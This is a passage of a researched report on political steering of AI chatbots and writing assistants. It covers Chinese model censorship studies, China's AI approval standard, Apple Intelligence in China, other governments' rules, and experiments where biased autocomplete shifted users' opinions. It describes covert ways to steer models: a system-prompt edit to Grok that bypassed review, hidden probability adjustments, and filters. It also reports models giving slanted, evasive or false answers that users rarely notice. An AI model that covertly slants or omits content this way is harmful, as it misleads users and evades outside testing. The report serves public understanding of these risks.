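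xAI said someone made this change by bypassing its review process, but did not say who. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. No state ordered this change, but a government that could give orders to a company, or to one employee with the right access, could use the same method.

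Users noticed the May edit quickly because Grok raised the subject where it was irrelevant. An instruction to describe protests as threats to public order would affect only writing about protests, so it might go unnoticed for months.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can now look for political instructions in them. This helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. People who download a model and run it themselves write their own system prompt, so they escape any rule in the provider's.

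### Changing the probabilities directly

The provider's software can also alter the scores just before it picks a word. Models normally turn scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(word i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of word i, e is about 2.718, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose that a sentence begins "People came to the square for a" and that only three words can follow. "Protest" has a score of 2, while "riot" and "gathering" each have 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the sum is 12.83, and "protest" gets 7.39/12.83, or 0.58. If the provider now subtracts 2 from the score of "protest", the probabilities change as follows:

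| Word | Original score | Original probability | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protest | 2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.16 |
| riot | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.42 |
| gathering | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.42 |

After the adjustment, "riot" is nearly three times as likely as "protest", which still appears about one time in six. The provider has not banned any word, and a tester who occasionally sees "protest" has no obvious reason to suspect a rule without the original scores for comparison. If the software always picks the most probable word, the same adjustment removes "protest" from this sentence altogether.

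This example also shows that the method is clumsy. A government that dislikes the word "protest" may not want "riot" to become twice as likely, and the model could still write "march" or "demonstration". Suppressing the whole subject would require adjusting the scores of many words in every language, even in sentences where those words are harmless. Fine-tuning works better because it teaches the model to change the scores according to context. There seems to be no public evidence that a chatbot provider has adjusted scores directly for political reasons, though Apple's hidden keyboard list similarly removes phrases from the predictions.

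A word's score can also change without visibly changing the answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared the scores that a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave to "Sorry", a common first word in its refusals, and "Okay". The model typically skips its written reasoning before refusing, and when the researchers made it do so, the balance moved towards refusal. It still refused only 3 of 100 requests, so a test of the finished answers alone would have missed most of the shift.

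### Classifiers around the model

A classifier estimates how likely a text is to break a rule, and the provider's software blocks the text if the estimate is too high. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports tests in which DeepSeek's online service left 12 topics unanswered. Four triggered the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight got an empty reply. The service usually shows R1's reasoning before the answer, but the reasoning was also missing in all 12 cases. The error message clearly points to a filter outside the model, though some of the empty replies could have been technical faults.

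*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that certain prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then erase the whole conversation from the chat history. A writer drafting in that conversation could lose the text.

Classifiers cause many false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million daily requests break a political rule, and that a classifier blocks 95% of them but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would correctly block 950 requests and wrongly block 9,990. Pan and Xu describe what may have been such an error, when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. It is unclear whether a classifier or the model itself caused that refusal.

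The main advantage of classifiers and system prompts for a censor is speed. WeChat was blocking mentions of Xi Jinping's "loosen clothing" slip two days after he made it, and retraining a large model for every such event would be impractical. A provider under political pressure would probably use fine-tuning for permanently censored subjects, such as the Tiananmen crackdown, and classifiers or the system prompt for current news. Someone who downloaded the model would then get only the permanent rules.

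### Refusals, omissions, false statements and slant

A model asked what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989 might refuse to answer, describe the square but omit the killings, or falsely say that nobody died. It might also mention the deaths but slant the account by calling the crackdown necessary to restore order. Most studies measure refusals well, but the other three responses are harder to measure and may matter more.

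Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models included in this comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

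The inaccuracy figure includes omissions as well as false statements, because Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. Some errors may also be ordinary mistakes by models with little information on the subject. All nine models date from 2023 or early 2025, so the percentages don't cover current products.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, separated the categories more clearly. Human raters read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four small models, apparently two answers to each of 16 critical or provocative questions. One answer could fall into several categories:

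| Model and developer | Refusal | Evasion | Wrong facts | Propaganda | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba | 0% | 12% | 22% | 94% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, DeepSeek | 0% | 41% | 34% | 78% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B, Zhipu | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini, Microsoft | 0% | 59% | 19% | 9% | 34% |

A test that counted only refusals would rank GLM-4 as the most censored of the four models, although GLM-4 was by far the most accurate. The DeepSeek model in this table is one of the six small models in which *R1dacted* found almost no censorship. *R1dacted* questioned the model in English and looked for refusals and stock replies, whereas Frank asked in Chinese and had people read the answers. Results for the same model can therefore differ greatly depending on the language and the definition of censorship.

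Evasive answers alone are poor evidence of a political rule. Microsoft's model gave them more often than any of the Chinese models, possibly because it contains few facts about Chinese politics. Evasion is also hard to identify. Two raters agreed perfectly on refusals and quite well on propaganda, but only moderately on wrong facts and even less on evasion.

Comparing R1's answers with its reasoning is a better way to detect omissions, since the reasoning shows that the model had the material. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports that 72 of the 646 answers (11.1%) contained none of the words in the topic, even though the reasoning contained some. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. Counting words is a crude method because it can flag answers that discuss the topic in other words and miss answers that mention the topic but leave out the important part.

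Control may be shifting from making models refuse questions to making them slant their answers. Frank asked successive models in Alibaba's Qwen family the same 16 Chinese questions and had another AI model score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). A 2024 model refused one question and averaged 4.33 on the rest, and a 2025 model refused four and averaged 4.83. Two models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5. These results are suggestive but rest on very few questions. Frank also tested 46 models on matched pairs of questions about Chinese and Western subjects, and the result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 depended heavily on the number of pairs. With eight pairs, it censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones, but with 32 the gap was only 9 points.

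A model can also slant an answer by adding something the user didn't ask for. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model mentioned international concern only vaguely, then added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

#### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were still fairly low for DeepSeek V3.1, which agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to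 TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The agency later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Moonshot model, with more questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Scores from the two evaluations are not comparable, but in the second, Kimi scored about as badly in Chinese as a DeepSeek R1 model from May 2025.

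NIST is hardly a neutral judge, since the US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test also counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it couldn't detect an American slant. Still, Pan and Xu used different questions and methods and found a difference in the same direction, so the basic finding is probably right. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers ability and cost but includes no political measure.

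### Questions and writing tasks

Nearly all of these studies tested models by asking them questions. The 646 DeepSeek prompts asked the model to comment on social issues, which is a little closer to a writing task, but they gave it no text to edit.

The best evidence on writing and organising comes from Liu and colleagues, who varied the kind of help requested as well as the place. Some of their 216 political requests asked only for help expressing an opinion, such as a statement about a policy, while others asked for help mobilising people, such as a public petition. The four Chinese models refused 33% of the opinion requests and 60% of the mobilisation requests. They refused to help mobilise people in support of the government more often (54%) than they refused to help someone criticise it (42%).

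This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, Kimi declined and pointed to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more political requests overall, but it is less certain that they are stricter about politics in particular. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. However, randomly relabelling the models as Chinese or American produced a difference at least that large about 24% of the time.

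Liu and colleagues mainly measured refusals, so their results provide little evidence about the quality or slant of the text the models did write. *R1dacted* covered summaries and translations and found no censorship in them. None of these studies asked a model to polish a writer's own political draft and then measured what changed.

### Orders or available text

Models may also pick up a slant from censored websites and state media without any government order. American models are good evidence of this, because Chinese law doesn't give their developers a reason to please Beijing. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants compare them. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time, compared with about 50%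 for questions that were not about China. When an AI model did the judging, it rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

Commercial models have very probably learned from state media. Given the first ten words of a phrase typical of Chinese state media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, GPT and Claude models tended to be more favourable to the governments of those with less press freedom when prompted in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if the available text causes the slant. As Fortune (2026) points out, none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated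 the American companies.

The text available for training can't fully explain why Chinese models refuse questions, though. If it did, refusals should depend more on the language of the question than on the developer's country. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be hard to explain if it came from general differences in technology or data.

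DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so their early training used largely the same text, yet V3 censored only 13% of the questions that R1 censored. Most of R1's stock replies must therefore come from later training. R1's reasoning also sometimes included information that its answers left out, so the model had learned that information.

Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's English questions accurately but refused 3 of the 16 Chinese ones. However, a Microsoft model also refused more in Chinese, so general caution about provocative questions could explain this result.

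Evidence of later training shows that a developer's choices caused the behaviour, but not that an official demanded it. The best evidence of official demands is China's rules on generative AI and the CAC's enforcement of them, which includes testing models before approval. According to an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the Chinese company 360 improved its systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content, and BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources". This is direct evidence that the state pressed companies to change both their classifiers and their training data, though it doesn't identify the words or documents they removed.

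Timing offers weaker support. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less often than the others. But this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

The cause is hardest to establish for slanted wording in a Chinese model's Chinese-language answers. State media in the training data and deliberate fine-tuning could each produce the same sentence, and outsiders rarely have the training records needed to tell the two causes apart.

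## Government approval of AI writing assistants

A company needs the government's approval before it can offer an AI writing assistant to the public in China. Officials can use this process to steer the tool by describing the content they don't want and setting pass marks, leaving the company to write the word lists and train the model.

### The 2023 measures and the filing system

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally is exempt. Providers must uphold socialist core values and are legally responsible for generated content as its producers. A provider that discovers illegal content must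 stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

That responsibility could make a provider very cautious about editing. When someone writes a protest leaflet in an ordinary word processor, the words are plainly their own, but if an assistant edits the leaflet, its provider may have to answer for the result. The provider's safest choice is to refuse to help.

The government's stated aims go beyond political control. Article 1, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, mentions the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. The measures also protect people's privacy, reputation and likeness, as many countries' laws do.

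Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people go through one of two procedures. A company offering its own model files it with the CAC. A company whose app directly uses an already filed model registers the app with the CAC's local office. English-language news reports tend to call both registration. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 completed filings and 955 local registrations by the end of October. It doesn't include the number of applications that failed or of companies that changed their models to pass.

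The notice also directs providers to display the name and filing number of the model behind their product. A writer can therefore find out whose model an assistant uses, but cannot tell from the filing number what the company trained the model to avoid.

### What the standard tests

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 contains detailed instructions for checking whether a model upholds socialist core values, which the measures lack. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

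*Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a standards seller's listing, marks the standard as "recommended", so the standard is not a law in itself. But its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approved. The organisations that drafted it include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several companies that must pass such tests, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

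The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of socialist core values, includes inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. To check for these risks, a company prepares a keyword list and three sets of questions:

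| Material | Minimum size | Minimum updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | The model refuses no more than 5% |

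Testers draw at least 1,000 of the general questions and at least 300 from each of the other two sets. Press reports sometimes confuse these tests. For example, Gadget Hacks' *Apple Intelligence Faces 2000-Question Censorship Test in China* states that a model must refuse 95% of 2,000 questions, but the 95% rate applies only to the questions that a model should refuse.

#### Who chooses the words

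The standard doesn't contain the keywords. It requires at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the core-values group and at least 100 for each of the nine types of discrimination, which makes:

8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500

The company can divide the other 7,500 among these risks as it likes, so two companies could meet the requirement with very different lists. This fits research on Chinese search engines and chat programs, whose lists had little in common, although those products are older than the standard.

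It also makes it harder to distinguish a state order from a company's choice. The state wants each provider to have a list and specifies its subjects, but the provider usually decides whether to include a particular poet's name.

Much of the required material has little to do with politics. The most openly political risks are subversion, the national image and national unity, and together they require at least 600 keywords and 150 general test questions. A company that expects officials to test these subjects hardest has a reason to add many more.

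#### Why refusing everything fails

The standard limits refusals because the easiest way for a model to avoid a forbidden answer is to refuse every question about politics. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A model tested on 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer must refuse at least 285 of the former and no more than 15 of the latter.

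If a tester asks how China chooses its president, a refusal counts against the model. An answer that calls the vote a formality might also count against it, if the tester decides that this harms the national image. A description of the official procedure would pass easily. On disputed subjects, the standard therefore favors an answer that officials find acceptable over an honest refusal. It doesn't require companies to produce propaganda, though, and many of the questions that a model is penalized for refusing presumably have accurate and harmless answers.

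This may help explain why newer Qwen models in Frank's small study refused fewer questions but gave more slanted answers. But users dislike refusals, so Alibaba had a commercial reason to reduce them anyway.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A company can't meet it just by strictly filtering an uncensored model's output, so it has to change the model's behaviour, usually through training. A model can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, so companies have a reason to add filters as well.

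The standard also covers training data. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Foreign data must be "reasonably combined" with Chinese data, but the standard gives no ratio. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could fail the 5% check, and the company would then be unable to use the site's sports and science coverage either.

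In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET argues that China's generative AI safety standards reflect the leadership's fear of content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and that companies rushing to release new models may not heed them. CSET also criticises the standards body for becoming less transparent. The government issued this standard in April 2025, but the text did not appear on the body's website until the end of June.

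### Editing a user's own text

The tests consist of questions put to the model. None specifically covers rewriting, proofreading or summarising, so a writing assistant could pass without anyone checking what it does to a user's draft.

The duties that apply after launch matter more to writers. Providers must check what users enter, using keywords or classifiers, and must announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. A historian who pastes in a chapter about 1989 one page at a time might count as a repeat offender.

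When a model runs on the user's device, the standard also requires a security module that checks generated content against a keyword list. Suppose the writer from the first section asks a phone to correct the misspelling in "Come to the square on Saturday to protst and remember June Fourth." A faithful correction still contains "June Fourth", and the filter has to check it because the model generated it. The rule about what the model may write therefore also limits which of the user's own sentences it may correct.

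The standard doesn't specify what the module should do when it finds a match. A provider could display an error message, return nothing or have the model produce a version without the phrase. The last option would be the hardest for the writer to notice.

The module must also keep safety logs, and the software must be able to upload them when the phone is online or export them locally. The standard doesn't define what a log contains or who may read it. A log might record only that a keyword matched, or it might include the sentence containing it. In China, whether writing stays private when the model runs on the user's own phone therefore depends on how the provider designs the logs.

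### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices, is the most closely watched foreign product to go through this process. It reached iPhones elsewhere in October 2024, but as of 8 December 2026 Apple had not released it to the public in mainland China. Developers have had a test version since 4 November. AppleInsider's *RC builds of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 land as full release nears* (2026) reported on 7 December that Apple had issued a potentially final version of iOS 27.3, the update that contains the features. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) said the public release was expected the following week.

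Apple needed more than one approval. The CAC registered Apple's on-device service for iPhones in July 2026, as Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported on the 15th. In October the industry ministry gave Apple permits to add Alibaba's models to its phones, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A headline of 9 November, linked from 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reports that Apple had completed another filing covering its tablets and laptops.

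#### Two kinds of writing help

Apple announced the Chinese features on 31 October. According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), they include tools that rewrite, proofread and summarise text. A separate function, "Compose with Qwen", uses Alibaba's model to write new text from a prompt. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its description matches other reports on the test version.

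The rewriting and proofreading tools probably run on the phone. The CAC's approval was for an on-device service, and 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026) reports that users must download up to 7 GB of data before turning the features on. Qwen handles tasks in the cloud, and the phone notifies users before passing it a task. Users can leave the Qwen integration off, and Apple promises to ask permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image. Alibaba has said it won't train its models on these requests.

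Users can keep a draft away from Alibaba by declining to use Qwen, but the content rules still apply because Apple's own service had to meet them too. Writers can learn from the permission request where their text is going, but not whether either model will treat a political sentence differently from any other.

It is less certain whose model rewrites users' text. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, relaying a Reuters report from August 2026, says that Apple trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support and was the first foreign company to get approval for its own model in mainland China. If so, Apple's model most likely edits users' text, while Qwen writes new text. Apple's October announcement, as China Daily reported it, doesn't say which model the editing tools use.

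Apple had also published a Chinese guide to using Qwen with Siri and the writing tools, but soon deleted it. In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, Lovejoy suggested that China permits only Chinese models so that the government can monitor how people use them. This is a reasonable worry about text sent to Qwen, but Lovejoy inferred this motive, partly from a report that Mac users would need a Qwen account. Apple now lets people sign in through Apple instead, which may reduce the information Alibaba gets about them, but it is still unclear what the authorities can demand.

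#### The reported filter

In February 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Alibaba was building software for Apple's devices that would analyse and modify the output of Apple's models, according to MacRumors' summary, *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*. The software would let the Chinese government direct what was filtered, without users knowing.

The report described a Chinese layer on top of Apple's existing models, at a time when Apple hoped to launch as early as May 2025. Apple doesn't appear to have confirmed this design, which may have changed since. A model trained specially for China might need less correction. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (December 2026) stated that devices sold in mainland China download a local content filter, but gave no source.

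Nevertheless, the phone very likely has some kind of filter, because the standard requires one for every on-device model. The main uncertainties are who built it, which words it contains and what users see when it finds a match. Alibaba may have supplied it, or Apple may have written its own, as it did for its engraving service.

MacDailyNews also reports that phones sold in mainland China keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad. If so, the content rules still apply to those phones outside China, just as WeChat's filter still applies to mainland accounts.

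#### Approval of updates

A single approval would give the government limited control over software that changes every few months. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* states that Apple must also let the Chinese government approve updates to the models, but it doesn't name a source.

The published rules partly support the claim. The standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after an important update, which is different from official approval. But the CAC's latest notice records a change to one service's filing, so the regulator tracks at least some changes. Major updates probably need some form of official clearance, but it is unclear whether small ones do.

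Gadget Hacks reports that Apple's devices will detect an outdated model and switch Apple Intelligence off until the user downloads a new one. The standard requires only repeated reminders to people who haven't updated for a long time. Gadget Hacks is a weak source because it mainly summarises other outlets, and Apple doesn't seem to have confirmed the claim. Anyone with the released version could test it by not updating their phone.

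If the report is right, users could not keep an older model that handled political text more freely. Researchers would also find it harder to compare versions, because the old one would stop working soon after its replacement was released.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the Chinese writing tools on political text, although developers have had access since November. It is therefore unknown whether the proofreading tool would correct the sentence about June Fourth, refuse to correct it, or remove part of it. Apple's engraving filter and keyboard list are good reasons to check, but they are weak evidence of how the writing tools behave.

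### India and Vietnam

India also tried to require permission for AI models, but withdrew the requirement within two weeks. In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A government minister said the answer broke Indian law. In an advisory on 1 March, the IT ministry told large platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to the Indian public. It also told them to ensure that their models did not threaten the integrity of elections.

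The ministry presented this as protection against unreliable technology. Start-up founders objected that it would slow Indian companies, and lawyers doubted that the ministry could create such a duty through an advisory. On 15 March, the ministry issued a new version in which it dropped the permission requirement but kept the election clause and told companies to label unreliable models.

Three days before that, Google had said it would restrict Gemini's answers about India's coming election. It had announced similar limits for the American election in December 2023, so it might have done the same in India even without pressure, though the move looks like a response to it. The phrase "integrity of elections" is vague enough that a cautious company could easily take it to cover criticism of a candidate.

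Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, applies to people who use AI as well as to companies that develop or supply it. It bans using AI to create forged content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Vietnamese officials decide what harms national security, and human rights groups have long criticised the country for imprisoning peaceful critics under its laws against anti-state propaganda. A provider may therefore choose not to help with political writing at all. Officials present the law as a way to promote AI while managing its risks, and many democracies also have rules against harmful deepfakes. Unlike China's standard, Vietnam's law sets no political test questions or refusal rates.

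### Two American orders

The US government has issued two orders about words and AI, but neither requires a company to get approval before offering a writing assistant to the public.

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, governs which AI models federal agencies buy. It requires models to be "truth-seeking", meaning that they should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires neutrality, meaning that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks these principles, the company may have to pay for the model's removal.

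The order's stated reason is the accuracy of official information. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders. Google's Gemini had this fault. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

Critics expect the order to affect more than federal purchases. The digital rights group EFF argued in August 2025 that the order was an attempt to strong-arm companies into adapting their models to the administration's views. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company might prefer to change the one that everybody uses. The order's idea of neutrality is also one-sided, because its only example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

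Still, the order is much less restrictive than the Chinese system, because Americans can keep using the products of a company that refuses its terms. The order also lets companies show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results, though it requires disclosure only to the government.

The other order, from September 2026, directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The legal definition stays the same. The order applies only to the agencies' own language, so it doesn't require Apple or Microsoft to change autocomplete.

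An agency could enforce the new term by setting its word processors to replace the old one. This would be substitution, but only in the government's own documents. There seems to be no public report of an agency doing this. The term could also spread to other people's writing without the government ordering any company to use it, if models learn it from federal websites as they have learned phrases from Chinese state media.

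## What biased suggestions do to writers and readers

A government that biases a writing tool's suggestions may change what people write, what they believe, or both. Writers can accept an official phrase to save time without agreeing with it, or reject all the suggestions but still change their minds after reading them. To test both possibilities, researchers have given people biased writing assistants, read what they wrote and then asked for their opinions.

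### The 2023 experiment

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made its suggestions favor one side.

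People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as the control group, who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants shifted the views expressed in the writing by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. They shifted opinions in a later survey by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. In that survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

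Some of the shift in the writing came from haste. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while posts that took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. Convenience can't explain the whole effect, because the slower writers had enough time to write five sentences on their own and their posts still shifted.

### Two larger experiments

In March 2026, some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another had an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of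 testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete group's average position ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's than the control group's did. This could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in four moved two points and the rest didn't move.

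The fixed list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, which suggests that the arguments alone do not explain the shift and that something about receiving them while writing matters. However, the list appeared once, before the task, while the suggestions kept appearing as people decided what to say next, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing from that of timing and repetition.

About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. Because these people chose to accept nothing, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that also happened here, the people who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than the average participant, so self-selection is less likely to explain their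 shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

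This time the researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants with the assistant moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not move. The earlier measurement fixes a weakness of the 2023 experiment, in which participants were asked to recall their original opinion only after they had finished writing.

Few people noticed the bias or its influence on them. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues had found that only 10% of people who agreed with their assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Supporters of a government may therefore be the least likely to notice that an assistant favours it.

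### Do warnings help?

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they started writing that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

Warnings have also had little effect in other settings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. The banner did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

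Just telling people that text comes from AI may have even less effect. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed 122 Spanish speakers statements about men and women, half of them from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that some statements were AI-generated did not change how much they agreed with the statements. But the study was small and had no writing task, and participants did not learn which statements came from AI.

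One type of warning did partly work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. A milder version without the picture cut the effect by 23%, and both versions worked better than a general notice that AI can be biased.

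This warning may have worked because it named a political opponent, or because ChatGPT was openly arguing with people, which gave them something to resist, while autocomplete offers to finish the writer's sentence. The studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell which one matters. Even the strongest warning left about 70% of the persuasion intact, so a label on a steered writing assistant would be a weak safeguard.

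### Why writing may change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift in opinion. People may feel uncomfortable when their essay and their opinion conflict, and adjust the opinion (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinions partly from what they have written (self-perception). Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey (biased scanning). The experiments were not designed to test which explanation is right. The third best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since they had no borrowed sentences to justify.

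*Reactive Writers* examines what happens while people write with a slanted assistant. Its researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they had used one, while replaying their sessions to them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They found that people judge suggestions instead of recalling their own ideas, a pattern they call reactive writing.

Suggestions influence writers in three steps. First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention, often before they have finished a thought. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, and often accepts it if they roughly agree. Finally, the writer adds their own phrasing and examples but usually keeps the main idea. This process could be especially persuasive, because people tend to find arguments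 more convincing when they have helped to develop them and feel in control.

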